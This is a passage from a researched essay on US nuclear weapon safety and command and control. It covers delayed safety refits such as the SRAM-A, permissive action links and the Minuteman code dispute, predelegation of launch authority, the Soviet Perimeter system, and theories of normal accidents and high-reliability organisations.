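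Stan Spray led the Sandia group that burned and crushed weapon parts to find out how they would fail. His exhibits included circuit boards, whose material normally insulates the circuits from one another. Intense heat can char that material into a conductor, letting current reach parts the designers meant to isolate. Melted solder can also reconnect a broken circuit. Engineers therefore could not assume that a badly burned weapon was inert.

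Cotter and Graves visited Sandia to see hardware from Spray's tests and from real accidents. According to Stevens, both men reacted angrily. But Colonel Richard Brodie, who worked for Cotter, soon arranged for IHE to be required in the B77, the only new weapon then in development. Brodie later joined Sandia and became one of the main advocates of refitting the stockpile.

Spray's presentation became known as the Burned Board Briefing. Stevens estimated that by mid-1985 Sandia had given about 245 briefings, attended by about 800 people from outside the laboratory, including generals and civilian heads of the military services. By 1990 about 5,000 people had attended one.

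Not all experts found the argument convincing. The Air Force's inspector general, Major General Howard Leaf, asked a consultant named Harold Smith to check it. Smith thought fire damage would cause short circuits, which would carry current away from the sensitive parts and leave the weapon unable to fire. He saw this as a threat to reliability, not safety. Stevens calls this view incredibly naive.

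Smith may well have been right about most fires. But the official limit was one premature detonation in a million accidents, and engineers could rely on short circuits to meet it only if they knew that short circuits almost always disabled the weapon. Spray's tests gave them reason to doubt that.

### Refit or replace?

Stevens describes most of the official response to Fowler as delay in the form of further studies. In May 1975 officials from the two departments agreed on a one-year safety review of the whole stockpile, and Stevens praises its technical work. At about the same time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a separate study of the weapons' control and security. They did not give Sandia the results, although a Sandia employee had worked on the study full time.

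In 1977 Brodie used the joint safety review to draw up a schedule of refits, retirements and replacements. He found that the laboratories and factories had the capacity to carry it out alongside the work they already expected to do. The Energy Department sent the proposal to the Pentagon in September 1978.

Pentagon officials accepted the goal in March 1979, but they preferred to replace old weapons and would consider refits only if these did not interfere with producing new ones. They approved two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and wanted to exclude 17 more. The government eventually refitted only three types of weapon, although it retired some of the others early or changed how the services deployed them. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told a House committee that the budget did not include the money requested for the programme.

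Replacing a warhead can add ENDS, IHE and other improvements together, while refitting it uses factory time on a weapon the services may soon retire. But if the new weapon is late, the old one stays in service longer. The government cancelled the B77, which was meant to have both ENDS and IHE, in December 1977 because of its cost. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was designing its nuclear parts, blamed ENDS for the expense. Later reviews attributed it to the large number of new technologies the designers had tried to use at once.

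Even when a new bomb had the safety devices, a service could choose to bypass them. In late 1977 the Air Force was preparing to use the B61-5 bomb, which had ENDS, on F-4 fighters. The F-4s were too old to send the bomb all its pre-arming signals after take-off. At the Air Force's request, Sandia had put a switch on the outside of the bomb that could override one of its two safety components. Under the proposed rules, ground crews would set the switch to override when they loaded the bomb and leave it there throughout the alert.

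Sandia objected in December 1977. F-4s had suffered several electrical faults in the previous four years, one of which had operated a safety component in a bomb. With one strong link bypassed, the chance of a failure in an accident would rise from about one in a million to one in a thousand. Energy Department officials nevertheless approved interim rules, and a review group that visited a base in West Germany recommended making them final. Leon Smith, Sandia's member of the group, argued that crews could wait until just before take-off to set the switch and still meet their deadline. Sandia did not take the dispute further, partly because the F-4 was about to lose its nuclear role.

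### Two accidents in one week

On 15 September 1980, a B-52 carrying a dozen nuclear weapons, including SRAM-As, caught fire during an alert exercise at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. An expert later told a closed Senate hearing that the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way.

Three days later, a technician working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded in its silo early the next morning and threw its nine-megaton warhead into the air. One airman died and 21 people were injured, but the warhead did not detonate. Peurifoy went to the site as Sandia's representative.

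The Grand Forks fire was the kind of accident that the House Armed Services Committee panel later feared for the W69. An engine fire during a readiness drill might reach a bomber's missiles and scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. Another aircraft might also crash into a loaded bomber, because the alert aircraft stood near active runways.

Peurifoy had briefed Leaf three months before the fire, and did so again in January 1981. According to Stevens, Leaf's interest led SAC to improve its fire-fighting and to change how bombers on alert started their engines. SAC could make these useful changes without removing any weapons from alert. But the older warheads stayed the same, and the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

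### Two reviews and a senator

In 1985 President Reagan asked a task group under William Clark, his former national security adviser, to review how the Defense and Energy departments managed nuclear weapons. The group judged their overall relationship sound. But it found it "distressing" that safety modifications had started only in 1984, although engineers had worked out how to make them by 1973. It recommended a senior council to oversee joint work on the weapons, and Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council.

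The council's responsibilities included the safety of existing weapons, so in February 1988 Peurifoy asked Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programmes, to arrange for it to visit Sandia for a briefing. Peurifoy received no reply. The next month, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's under secretary, Joseph Salgado. Salgado agreed that it was serious and that both secretaries should have heard about it, but he said Wade was the right person to deal with it.

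The Energy Department also hired Gordon Moe, a consultant who had once worked at Sandia, to lead a review of its safety management, with Peurifoy as his technical adviser. In July 1988 Moe's group concluded that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the government resolved the outstanding problems. The group wanted the Energy Department's member to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council whenever it discussed safety. It also proposed a special committee to bring safety problems to the council, and the departments set up that committee more than a year later.

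Some of the caution still came from within Sandia. In early 1989 Welber received a draft letter to the under secretary about the laboratory's concerns. He softened the wording and sent it instead to Wade, the official he normally reported to, to protect their relationship. Wade did not answer. Peurifoy had meanwhile asked Sandia's lawyers whether the laboratory had done enough over the years to tell the government about its concerns. They decided it had.

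John Glenn, an Ohio senator and former astronaut, finally took the problem to someone who could act on it. He was in New Mexico in April 1989 to campaign for a colleague, and Sandia briefed the two senators for half a day. Peurifoy's talk interested Glenn, who asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, had heard about the problem. Glenn was due to travel with Watkins soon and said he would raise it.

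Moe was then asked to brief Watkins and Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, and he insisted that Peurifoy attend. One of Sandia's executives refused to pay for the trip. Narath, who had opposed the refits in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day but eventually let him go to the briefing.

### The missile comes off alert

The SRAM-A stayed on alert for a time after the briefings. The new safety committee ordered a study of the missile, and Robert Barker, Cheney's assistant for atomic energy, insisted that it include numerical estimates of the risk. The Energy Department's member of an earlier safety group had already dissented, saying that the missile failed to meet the standards. When Sandia's staff tried to include the problem in the annual safety report to the president, junior officers working for the two departments resisted.

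At hearings in spring 1990, members of Congress asked the directors of the three weapons laboratories about the W69. All three expressed concern, Livermore's director most strongly. In late May, R. Jeffrey Smith of the *Washington Post* reported that the Defense Department had decided to keep the missile on alert, and described the dispute between the departments. In early June, the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the whole stockpile. That same week, Cheney ordered SAC to remove the missiles from its alert bombers until the study was complete.

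The study was finished in July, and its numbers supported the minority opinion. In December, more than 16 years after Fowler's letter, Cheney made the peacetime ban on loading the missiles permanent.

The press report probably hastened the decision. Cheney had known about the problem for months, but he acted within about two weeks of the story. The Cold War was also ending, though. The Berlin Wall had fallen the previous November, so keeping the missile on alert mattered less than it had in 1974 or even 1988. Stevens credits Moe's persistence and the leak to the press, and rejects the idea that the laboratory directors forced the decision. Stevens says Moe's persistence annoyed the military customers of his consulting firm, and that Moe left the firm for several years.

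### Which explanations hold up?

The Pentagon's preference for new weapons explains more of the delay than anything else. It was written policy from 1979, and the House Armed Services Committee panel confirmed that the improvement programme had given priority to new production. This preference also explains why progress was uneven. Peurifoy could require ENDS in every new design from the early 1970s because designers could plan for it from the start, but refits of old weapons had to compete with new ones for money and factory time. Each year, the promise of replacements made it seem reasonable to put off refits, and the delays added up.

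Officials could fix weapons faster when they wanted to. The panel praised how quickly some nuclear artillery shells were modified after a serious safety problem was discovered. One possible reason these were fixed faster than the W69 is that their fault was newly discovered, while officials could regard the W69 as merely old because it had been designed before the modern safety devices existed.

The services' influence over the safety reviews also contributed to the delays, especially after 1985. Richard Hahn, an Energy Department member of the safety committee, and Stevens both thought the committee's members voted along departmental lines. The Defense Department could outvote the Energy Department five to one on the body the committee reported to. But the Energy Department itself was often a weak advocate for safety. The post that Wade filled had no permanent holder for more than three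 years before October 1990, and department officials approved the F-4 rules over Sandia's objection.

Reluctance to admit past mistakes affected the first decision, in 1974, when two Sandia executives gave it as a reason. Its influence on later decisions is harder to trace because officials had little reason to put such a motive in writing. Cotter's anger could have come from the same reluctance, but the threat to alert operations might have made him just as angry.

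The people responsible for the weapons knew about the problem, since thousands of insiders attended the briefings, but secrecy kept it from people with no stake in the programme. The public could not ask why the weapons were still on alert, and officials who did nothing faced no consequences. Glenn had access to the secrets as a senator but did not depend on either department for his career, and he made more progress in one conversation than Sandia had in years.

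### The case for waiting

The services had a good safety record. The House Armed Services Committee panel commended both departments because no accident had scattered plutonium since airborne alert ended in 1968, and none had ever produced a nuclear yield. Throughout the 1970s and most of the 1980s, the services were preparing for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Taking a weapon off alert was certain to reduce readiness, in exchange for a lower chance of an accident that might never happen. Retirements eventually removed most of the unsafe weapons, as defenders of replacement had predicted, but largely because the Cold War ended. President Bush cancelled SRAM II, the intended successor to the SRAM-A, in September 1991.

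Greg Mello made the best-known case against further safety changes in the Los Alamos Study Group's 1995 paper. He argued that every weapon the United States planned to keep under the START II arms treaty was protected against accidental nuclear explosion, and that the government should aim for an optimum level of safety rather than the maximum. He thought money spent on reducing the tiny remaining risk could save more lives elsewhere, and put the risk of death from a nuclear weapons accident at very roughly a million times lower than that from other accidents. He also argued that new nuclear designs would be less reliable if the laboratories could not test them, and that making them would create waste and might encourage other countries to build weapons.

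Mello, an opponent of the weapons laboratories, could cite officials who had no obvious interest in agreeing with him. The Navy and the Defense Department had both rejected IHE for the W88, which would have cost more than $3 billion. Harold Smith, the consultant who had doubted Spray's findings in 1981, was now the senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons. He told Congress in 1994 that the stockpile was safe and becoming safer as older weapons were retired. Mello also reported that Drell himself no longer thought changes to the nuclear parts were worth their cost.

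This is a strong argument about the stockpile of 1995, when the bombers had already come off alert and the remaining weapons without ENDS were being retired. It does not justify the delay between 1974 and 1990, when those weapons sat on fuelled aircraft. Mello also distinguished between a weapon's nuclear parts and its electrical system, which he said Sandia could modify fairly routinely. ENDS mostly concerns the electrical system, so by his own reasoning the refit Peurifoy wanted was one of the cheaper and less risky safety improvements.

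### What the Drell panel wanted

The House Armed Services Committee panel, usually called the Drell panel, reported in December 1990. It wanted ENDS in every weapon. It thought that taking an unsafe weapon off alert was not enough if the services kept it for war, because crews would have to load it in a hurry during a crisis, when an accident was most likely.

The panel also proposed changes to how the government made safety decisions. The first was a "red team" for each weapon, a group of experts from outside its development team who would look for dangers the designers had missed. Los Alamos and Livermore would lead the reviews of each other's designs, and the Defense Nuclear Agency would examine how the services handled the weapon. If a red team and the designers could not agree, the red team could go to the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary, to the two secretaries.

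The panel also wanted a small committee of experienced civilians and retired officers to advise both secretaries directly, and the laboratory directors to have access to the secretaries on exceptional safety matters. Under such a rule, Welber would not have had to choose between writing to Wade and damaging relations with him.

The panel's most far-reaching proposal was that, in a dispute, someone should have to show that a weapon was safe, and a lack of evidence that it was dangerous should not be enough. In the argument over the W69, Energy Department engineers said that nobody could predict the behaviour of burned hardware well enough to calculate the risk, while Barker demanded a calculation. This uncertainty helped to keep the missile on alert because the critics had to prove that it was dangerous, but it would have been a reason to remove the missile if the Air Force had had to prove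 that it was safe.

A rule like this needs some limit, because nobody can prove that a nuclear weapon is perfectly safe. The panel accepted that "how safe is safe enough?" had no clear answer, and that at some point even a large effort would bring only small gains in safety.

The government adopted only some of the proposals. In 1991 Cheney and Watkins issued the joint policy statement the panel had asked for, which called safety, security, control and effectiveness all "of paramount importance". By the mid-1990s a joint advisory committee on surety was advising the two secretaries. It is unclear whether the departments ever created the red teams as the panel described them. The Energy Department's member can now chair the Nuclear Weapons Council on matters that mainly concern that department, but only if a majority of the council agrees, and most council members come from the Defense Department.

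The Energy Department rewrote its safety standards in 1995 and 1996 to cover both preventing accidents and limiting their effects. Stevens wrote in 2001 that the Defense Department's standards were still essentially those of 1960. The special safety committee that Moe's group had recommended lasted about five years. In 1994 the council merged it with its general committee to save time, although Hahn objected in writing that this would weaken its work on safety.

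## Did locks and central control cost readiness?

Strong links and weak links protect a weapon from fire, impact and stray current, but they don't stop an officer who can supply the proper signals from firing it. The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming, is meant to do that. Modern PALs are part of the warhead's design and allow only a few wrong attempts. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who studied the locks, quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Officials have still always treated PALs as a way to delay a thief or a rogue crew, not to stop them permanently.

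### Locks for the weapons in Europe

The first PALs were meant mainly to guard against allies. By 1961 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, some on allied aircraft and missiles, with an American custodian nearby. The National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies* reports that President Kennedy doubted this arrangement was legal. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending the allies more weapons until there were plans to lock them. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one.

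Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in May 1962. He listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in battle.
4. Keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign government had seized it.

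Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met part of the first aim. Meeting the last aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tampered with the lock, and nobody had developed one.

The cheapest of his five options, at about $3 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on quick alert. The most expensive, at about $23 million, covered every weapon committed to NATO, including those of American forces and of carrier aircraft in European waters. Kennedy chose the most expensive option on 6 June 1962, in the White House's National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over almost everything else.

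The first locks were fairly crude. Wiesner proposed an electro-mechanical lock that opened with a preset number for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. On bombs that could not easily take one, technicians would fit a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to fire. Crews would keep the plugs for short-range missiles and 8-inch shells in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no lock to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front, where an enemy was most likely to capture it.

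### What if the code never arrives?

Commanders objected that a lost code or a cut telephone line would leave them with useless weapons in wartime. Wiesner accepted that a locked weapon would not work if headquarters failed to send the code. But he thought the procedure could work wherever headquarters could send an order to fire, which it had to be able to do to have any control at all. If that was not good enough, the president could release the codes to the American custodians in the field, which would restore the earlier readiness. Wiesner also dismissed the worry that hastily built locks would make the weapons less reliable, because the equipment was simple.

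Wiesner's argument is sound for a crew that would wait for an order anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that headquarters has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a missile battery during an attack. If the crew may not fire without an order, the missile is usable 80 per cent of the time with or without a lock, as long as the code travels in the same message as the order. If the crew has advance permission to fire when it loses contact, an unlocked missile is always usable, but a locked one is still usable only 80 per cent of the time. A PAL therefore reduces readiness mainly when a government wants its forces to fight on without orders.

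A government can recover most of the loss by giving the code to several headquarters, any one of which can send it. If three headquarters each have an independent 80 per cent chance of getting through, the code arrives 99 per cent of the time, but it can also leak from any of them. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, a student paper by Elliott (2005), describes this trade-off between codes held only at the top, which can be lost in one strike, and codes held further down, which are easier to misuse.

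### Eight zeros

The best-known dispute about the locks concerns Minuteman. The first of these missiles were already on alert when the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locking them until officials had considered a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said he had personally made sure the locks were installed.

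Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara in January 2004 that the locks had been installed but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". According to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), SAC had set the combination to eight zeros, and the launch checklist required crews to check that no other digits had been dialled in. Blair thought SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might delay a wartime order.

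The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether this was true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with SAC's own manuals. The 1973 manual shows a panel of eight numbered wheels in the underground launch centre and states that they are set to zeros "under normal conditions". That phrase could mean that crews would dial in another number in wartime, but the wartime checklist, as Blair quotes it, has no step for entering a code. A crew member just turns the enabling switch. The March 1978 manual does contain such a step, which refers to an unlock code that would arrive with the launch order.

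According to SAC's official history for 1977, SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, so it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. This weakened the rule that nobody may be alone with the controls of a nuclear weapon. To compensate, SAC removed the enabling code from the launch centres, which in the history's words ended their "independent launch capability". Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years.

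The history, as Blair quotes it, does not mention zeros, so his evidence for the exact digits is the manual and his own memory. The Air Force's denial concerns only those digits. SAC's historian agrees with Blair on the more important point, that crews already had everything they needed to launch. Until 1977 the lock gave no protection against a crew that decided to fire, although the crew still had to turn its keys together. Press reports that date the zeros to 1962 are probably wrong, because the department was still undecided about the locks in August 1963.

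Crews now need codes both to enable a Minuteman III and to launch it. An officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol. No public evidence shows that the 1977 change made Minuteman less ready, but a loss of readiness would be hard to detect in peacetime tests. Hayes mentions simulated electronic launches twice a year and regular test launches commanded from aircraft, which show that orders get through when the transmitters are not under attack.

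### Submarines

During the Cold War, an American missile submarine carried everything its crew needed to fire. Radio waves penetrate seawater poorly, so a hidden submarine could receive only slow, one-way messages, and an enemy could try to destroy the few transmitters that sent them. If the crew had needed a code from outside, such an attack might have disarmed the force that was meant to survive if the others were destroyed. Submarines at sea also avoided the dangers that had prompted the locks in Europe, because allies and terrorists could not easily get aboard. Instead of locks, the Navy relied on a procedure in which several officers had to agree that an order was genuine and then act together.

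This seems to have changed in the 1990s. According to published accounts, a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the safeguards against unauthorised launch at the start of the decade, and by 1997 the Navy had fitted a coded device to its Trident submarines. The launch order now includes the combination to an onboard safe, which holds a key the crew needs to fire. The Navy has published few details. Elliott listed the lock status of Trident warheads as unknown in 2005, which is compatible with these accounts because the device is part of the submarine, not the warhead.

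The crew of Britain's patrolling submarine can still launch without any code from outside. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter that tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed.

### Predelegation

Eisenhower had already addressed the fear of being cut off in another way. In the mid-1950s he authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack without asking him first. On 22 May 1957 he extended this predelegation to other kinds of attack. Officials then spent more than two years drafting detailed instructions. Burr (2001) published these in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, after a request that had taken eight years.

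The instructions went to a handful of senior officers, including the heads of SAC and American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The version for SAC, which appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or his successor. It lapsed as soon as the commander could reach either of them. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, the commander had to confirm through approved procedures that the attack had happened.

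Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording because he did not want anyone to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He resisted passing the authority down to local commanders, and he insisted that the six or seven officers who read the instructions certify that they had shown them to nobody else. But the terms were still broad enough that the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons if Warsaw Pact troops had overwhelmed the American army in West Germany with conventional weapons alone.

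Feaver and Geers consider predelegation better than the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president, the leaders of Congress and then the cabinet, few of whom would know the war plans. Passing command automatically to the next surviving officer could leave several people acting as president at once if communications were intermittent. Predelegation keeps legal authority with the elected president, who can limit it or take it back. It also costs almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive every kind of attack would be enormously expensive and might be impossible to build.

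Their main objection is that a commander with this authority must also have everything needed to use it, including the codes for any locks. He could therefore make an illegal order look legal to everyone below him, so the system depends on his good judgement and loyalty. Curtis LeMay, who then ran SAC, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The instructions Eisenhower later approved for SAC covered retaliation and defence, but not such a strike.

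Instructions written in advance may also fit the actual war badly. By October 1968, according to Feaver and Geers, the standing plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if only one of them had attacked. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that commanders had the option of retaliating against just one country and would not answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

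Nobody outside the government knows how much of this delegated authority survives. The United States reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of it in 1976, but sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### Failing safe and failing deadly

Feaver calls these two approaches assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, only the leaders can enable the weapons to be fired, through locks, separate storage or codes that only they can send. If an enemy kills the leaders or cuts their communications, the weapons are not fired, so the force fails safe. Under delegative control, the people who hold the weapons can fire them, so a force that loses contact with its leaders may still launch, which is called failing deadly. Assertive control favours negative control and "never", while delegative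 control favours positive control and "always".

From the early 1960s the United States was putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe while the American commander there still had advance authority to use them. The locks stopped a sergeant or an allied pilot from using a weapon without permission, but the commander needed the codes to act on his authority.

Feaver's distinction describes a single arrangement well, but it suggests that each country has made a permanent choice. In his paper for the Nautilus Institute, Vipin Narang argues that every nuclear state gives up control at some point, because someone in the military eventually has to be able to fire. He groups states by whether they give crews the physical ability to fire, with or without permission to do so, in peacetime, early in a conflict, midway through or very late.

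In peacetime during the Cold War, the United States gave working nuclear weapons to bomber crews on airborne alert, submarine crews and, before permissive action links (PALs), many units in Europe. Narang thinks a government does this either because it trusts its people and procedures or because it expects its communications to fail as soon as a war starts. A government that trusts its people and procedures can become complacent, and even a small yearly risk of misuse adds up over decades.

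Narang writes that no other country delegates as much as the United States "did and does". The "does" is hard to reconcile with the changes to each part of the force. Minuteman crews have needed an outside code since 1977, the bombers' weapons have been in storage since 1991, and submarine crews probably need a combination from outside. If the accounts of the submarine device are right, most American crews now get the ability to fire only with the order itself. By Narang's test, the United States has moved a long way towards late delegation, while Britain still delegates in peacetime.

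China was his clearest example of a state that waits until the end to ready its weapons. In 2019 it kept most warheads in a central depot, away from the missiles, and the chairman of the Central Military Commission apparently had to approve each step towards readiness. Missile units practised attaching warheads as if China had already suffered a nuclear attack. The danger was that the order might never reach them. China could not delay so long if it adopted launch on warning, because it would have to launch before enemy warheads arrived, with no time to bring its own warheads from the depot to the missiles. It could still keep the launch codes in Beijing, but it would then depend on communications that an enemy would try to destroy first.

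Pakistan hands control of its nuclear weapons to officers in the field early in a conflict. In peacetime its leaders see little risk of a surprise attack, so they keep the weapons dispersed and under central control. But India has a stronger conventional army, and Pakistan hopes to deter an invasion by threatening to use short-range nuclear missiles called Nasr on the battlefield. Former Indian commanders have suggested attacking Pakistan's communications, so if the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably move Nasr batteries towards the front with few or no physical locks. Officers could then fire them even if they lost contact with their leaders. Narang warns that Pakistan might then have ten "redlines" for nuclear use instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would decide for himself whether the country was about to fall. The officers would have little practice at handling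 live weapons, and they would get that power at the most dangerous point in the conflict. But uncertainty about when they would fire may be part of what deters India.

Even tight control over nuclear weapons weakens once the president orders their use. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards concentrate on the period before that order. After a first limited strike, the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater, just when the president would be trying to show that he wanted to keep the war small.

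### Who delegates, and why?

Giles Arceneaux, another political scientist, also classifies states by when they delegate control. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) uses Feaver's two terms for delegation in peacetime and late in a crisis, and adds "conditional control" for states that delegate early in a crisis, such as Pakistan. It has no separate category for the middle of a war. Narang needed one for states such as Israel and South Africa, which he thought might reveal or test a weapon while losing a war to get the United States to help them.

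Arceneaux's larger contribution is an attempt to explain the timing. He criticises earlier theories for relying on American experience and for not explaining what happens when two pressures conflict, as when a country faces a dangerous neighbour but its leaders distrust the army. His theory uses three factors: whether the state has a conventionally stronger enemy, how serious the domestic threats to the regime are, and how much independence the armed forces have. He tested it with documents and interviews from India, Pakistan and South Africa.

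Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, writes that assertive control typically results from political distrust of the military. If this is right, fear of accidents is not the only reason leaders choose central control. Leaders who distrust the military would accept less readiness to protect themselves from their own generals, and the benefit for "never", a lower risk of accidental or unauthorized use, would be a side effect.

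Arceneaux considers assertive control the least dangerous kind in a crisis. He worries more about conditional control, because joining warheads to missiles can look like preparation for an attack, and lower-ranking officers gain the power to fire just as information becomes least reliable. He places Russia and North Korea in the conditional group, and writes that Russia keeps its warheads separate from its ballistic missiles in peacetime. This fits its shorter-range weapons, whose warheads are in central storage, but not its intercontinental missiles, hundreds of which are on high alert with their warheads attached. Russia, like the United States, probably has different arrangements for different weapons, and Narang suggests his own scheme should allow for this too.

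### Machines that guarantee retaliation

The Soviet Union tried to reconcile central control with certain retaliation through a partly automatic system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers, whose accounts broadly agree:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
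2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes and shock waves, and the system checked whether it could still contact the General Staff.
3. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, a few duty officers in a deep bunker received the authority to retaliate.
4. If they went ahead, they launched rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

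Soviet designers also considered a version of Perimeter that would operate without people, but the leadership rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, since killing him would not prevent retaliation. But it also placed the final decision with a few junior officers who would know almost nothing except the sensor readings. The main reason to have the system was to deter an American first strike, which it could not do because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

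The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In December 2024 Congress made it policy that artificial intelligence should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

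China accepted a narrower version of this the month before. In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no means of verification, and neither government could easily check the software in the other's command posts. It also leaves out the earlier steps that the American review had covered with the word "informing". Either country could use a machine to decide whether a radar track is a missile, or to recommend a response, and still comply. A president with less than ten minutes to judge a warning would formally make the decision but have little time to question the machine's output.

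## Is the conflict unavoidable?

Scott Sagan thought that leaders who demanded both "always" and "never" had asked for the impossible. Some researchers who study hazardous organisations disagree, because they have found some that work under pressure for years with almost no accidents. Many weapon engineers also disagreed, because they thought much of the conflict came from decisions not to pay for safety devices that already existed.

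### Are accidents normal?

Sagan built on the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Operators there misunderstood a small fault, which nearly caused a disastrous release of radiation. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises Perrow's theory. He expected accidents in any system that has both interactive complexity, meaning that its parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone has time to understand and stop it. Extra safety devices add complexity, so they can create new ways to fail.

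Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons in *Limits of safety* (1995), a conference abstract. He lists hidden common-mode failures and faults that spread quickly. He adds that the "parochial interests" of people in these organisations limit what they learn from accidents. He expected newer nuclear states to run even greater risks than the United States.

The response to an accident in March 1958 shows how reducing one danger can increase another. A B-47 dropped a bomb, without its nuclear capsule, into a garden at Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The chemical explosive wrecked a house and slightly injured six members of the family living there. According to the Center for Defense Information, the Air Force then ordered crews to lock their bombs in place. This made accidental drops less likely but increased the danger in a crash, presumably because a crew in trouble could no longer drop the bomb quickly.

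On this view, better management reduces the risk of accidents but does not eliminate it, and even a small yearly risk adds up. A risk of 1 per cent a year means about a 40 per cent chance of at least one accident over 50 years. Halving the yearly risk still leaves a chance of about 22 per cent.

The theory is hard to test. Perrow put nuclear weapons, aircraft and early-warning systems in his most dangerous category. Leveson and colleagues point out that commercial flying is very safe, while mining and oil refining, which he placed in safer categories, have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, in which case his categories cannot also explain the accidents.

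### Can a good organisation meet both demands?

Karlene Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that research on "high-reliability organisations" began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. She was one of its founders, with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. They and their colleagues looked for hazardous organisations with long safety records, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found that these shared technical expertise, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and close attention to small failures. They also thought that safety depended on front-line workers, who know their equipment best and may have to get round a foolish rule in an emergency.

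American nuclear forces had several of these strengths. Crews trained constantly, and the House Armed Services Committee panel praised the services for "extreme care and high professionalism". SAC kept armed bombers on ground alert for more than two decades after the Thule crash without another accident that scattered plutonium.

Studies of other industries are less helpful than they look. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors so that a mistake in one rarely affects the next, while missile crews on alert have much less slack. Leveson and colleagues conclude that most of the organisations studied were neither especially complex nor tightly coupled, so their safety does not refute Perrow.

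The advice about foolish rules is also dangerous in a nuclear force. Negative control depends on officers following rules that may seem pointless on a quiet night. By Blair's account, Minuteman crews slept on duty for years before SAC allowed it. A crew that improvises after losing contact with headquarters might meet the "always" requirement, or it might start a war by mistake.

Leveson and colleagues also complain that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A missile crew that carries out every valid order within minutes is highly reliable, but if the president gave the order because of a false alarm, that reliability leads to disaster.

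### What can 32 accidents prove?

The best evidence for optimism is that no American nuclear weapon accident has produced a nuclear yield. Leveson and colleagues cite this against Perrow, but they also note that Sagan's near misses could reflect either luck or strong defences. Some arithmetic shows that few conclusions can be drawn from the record.

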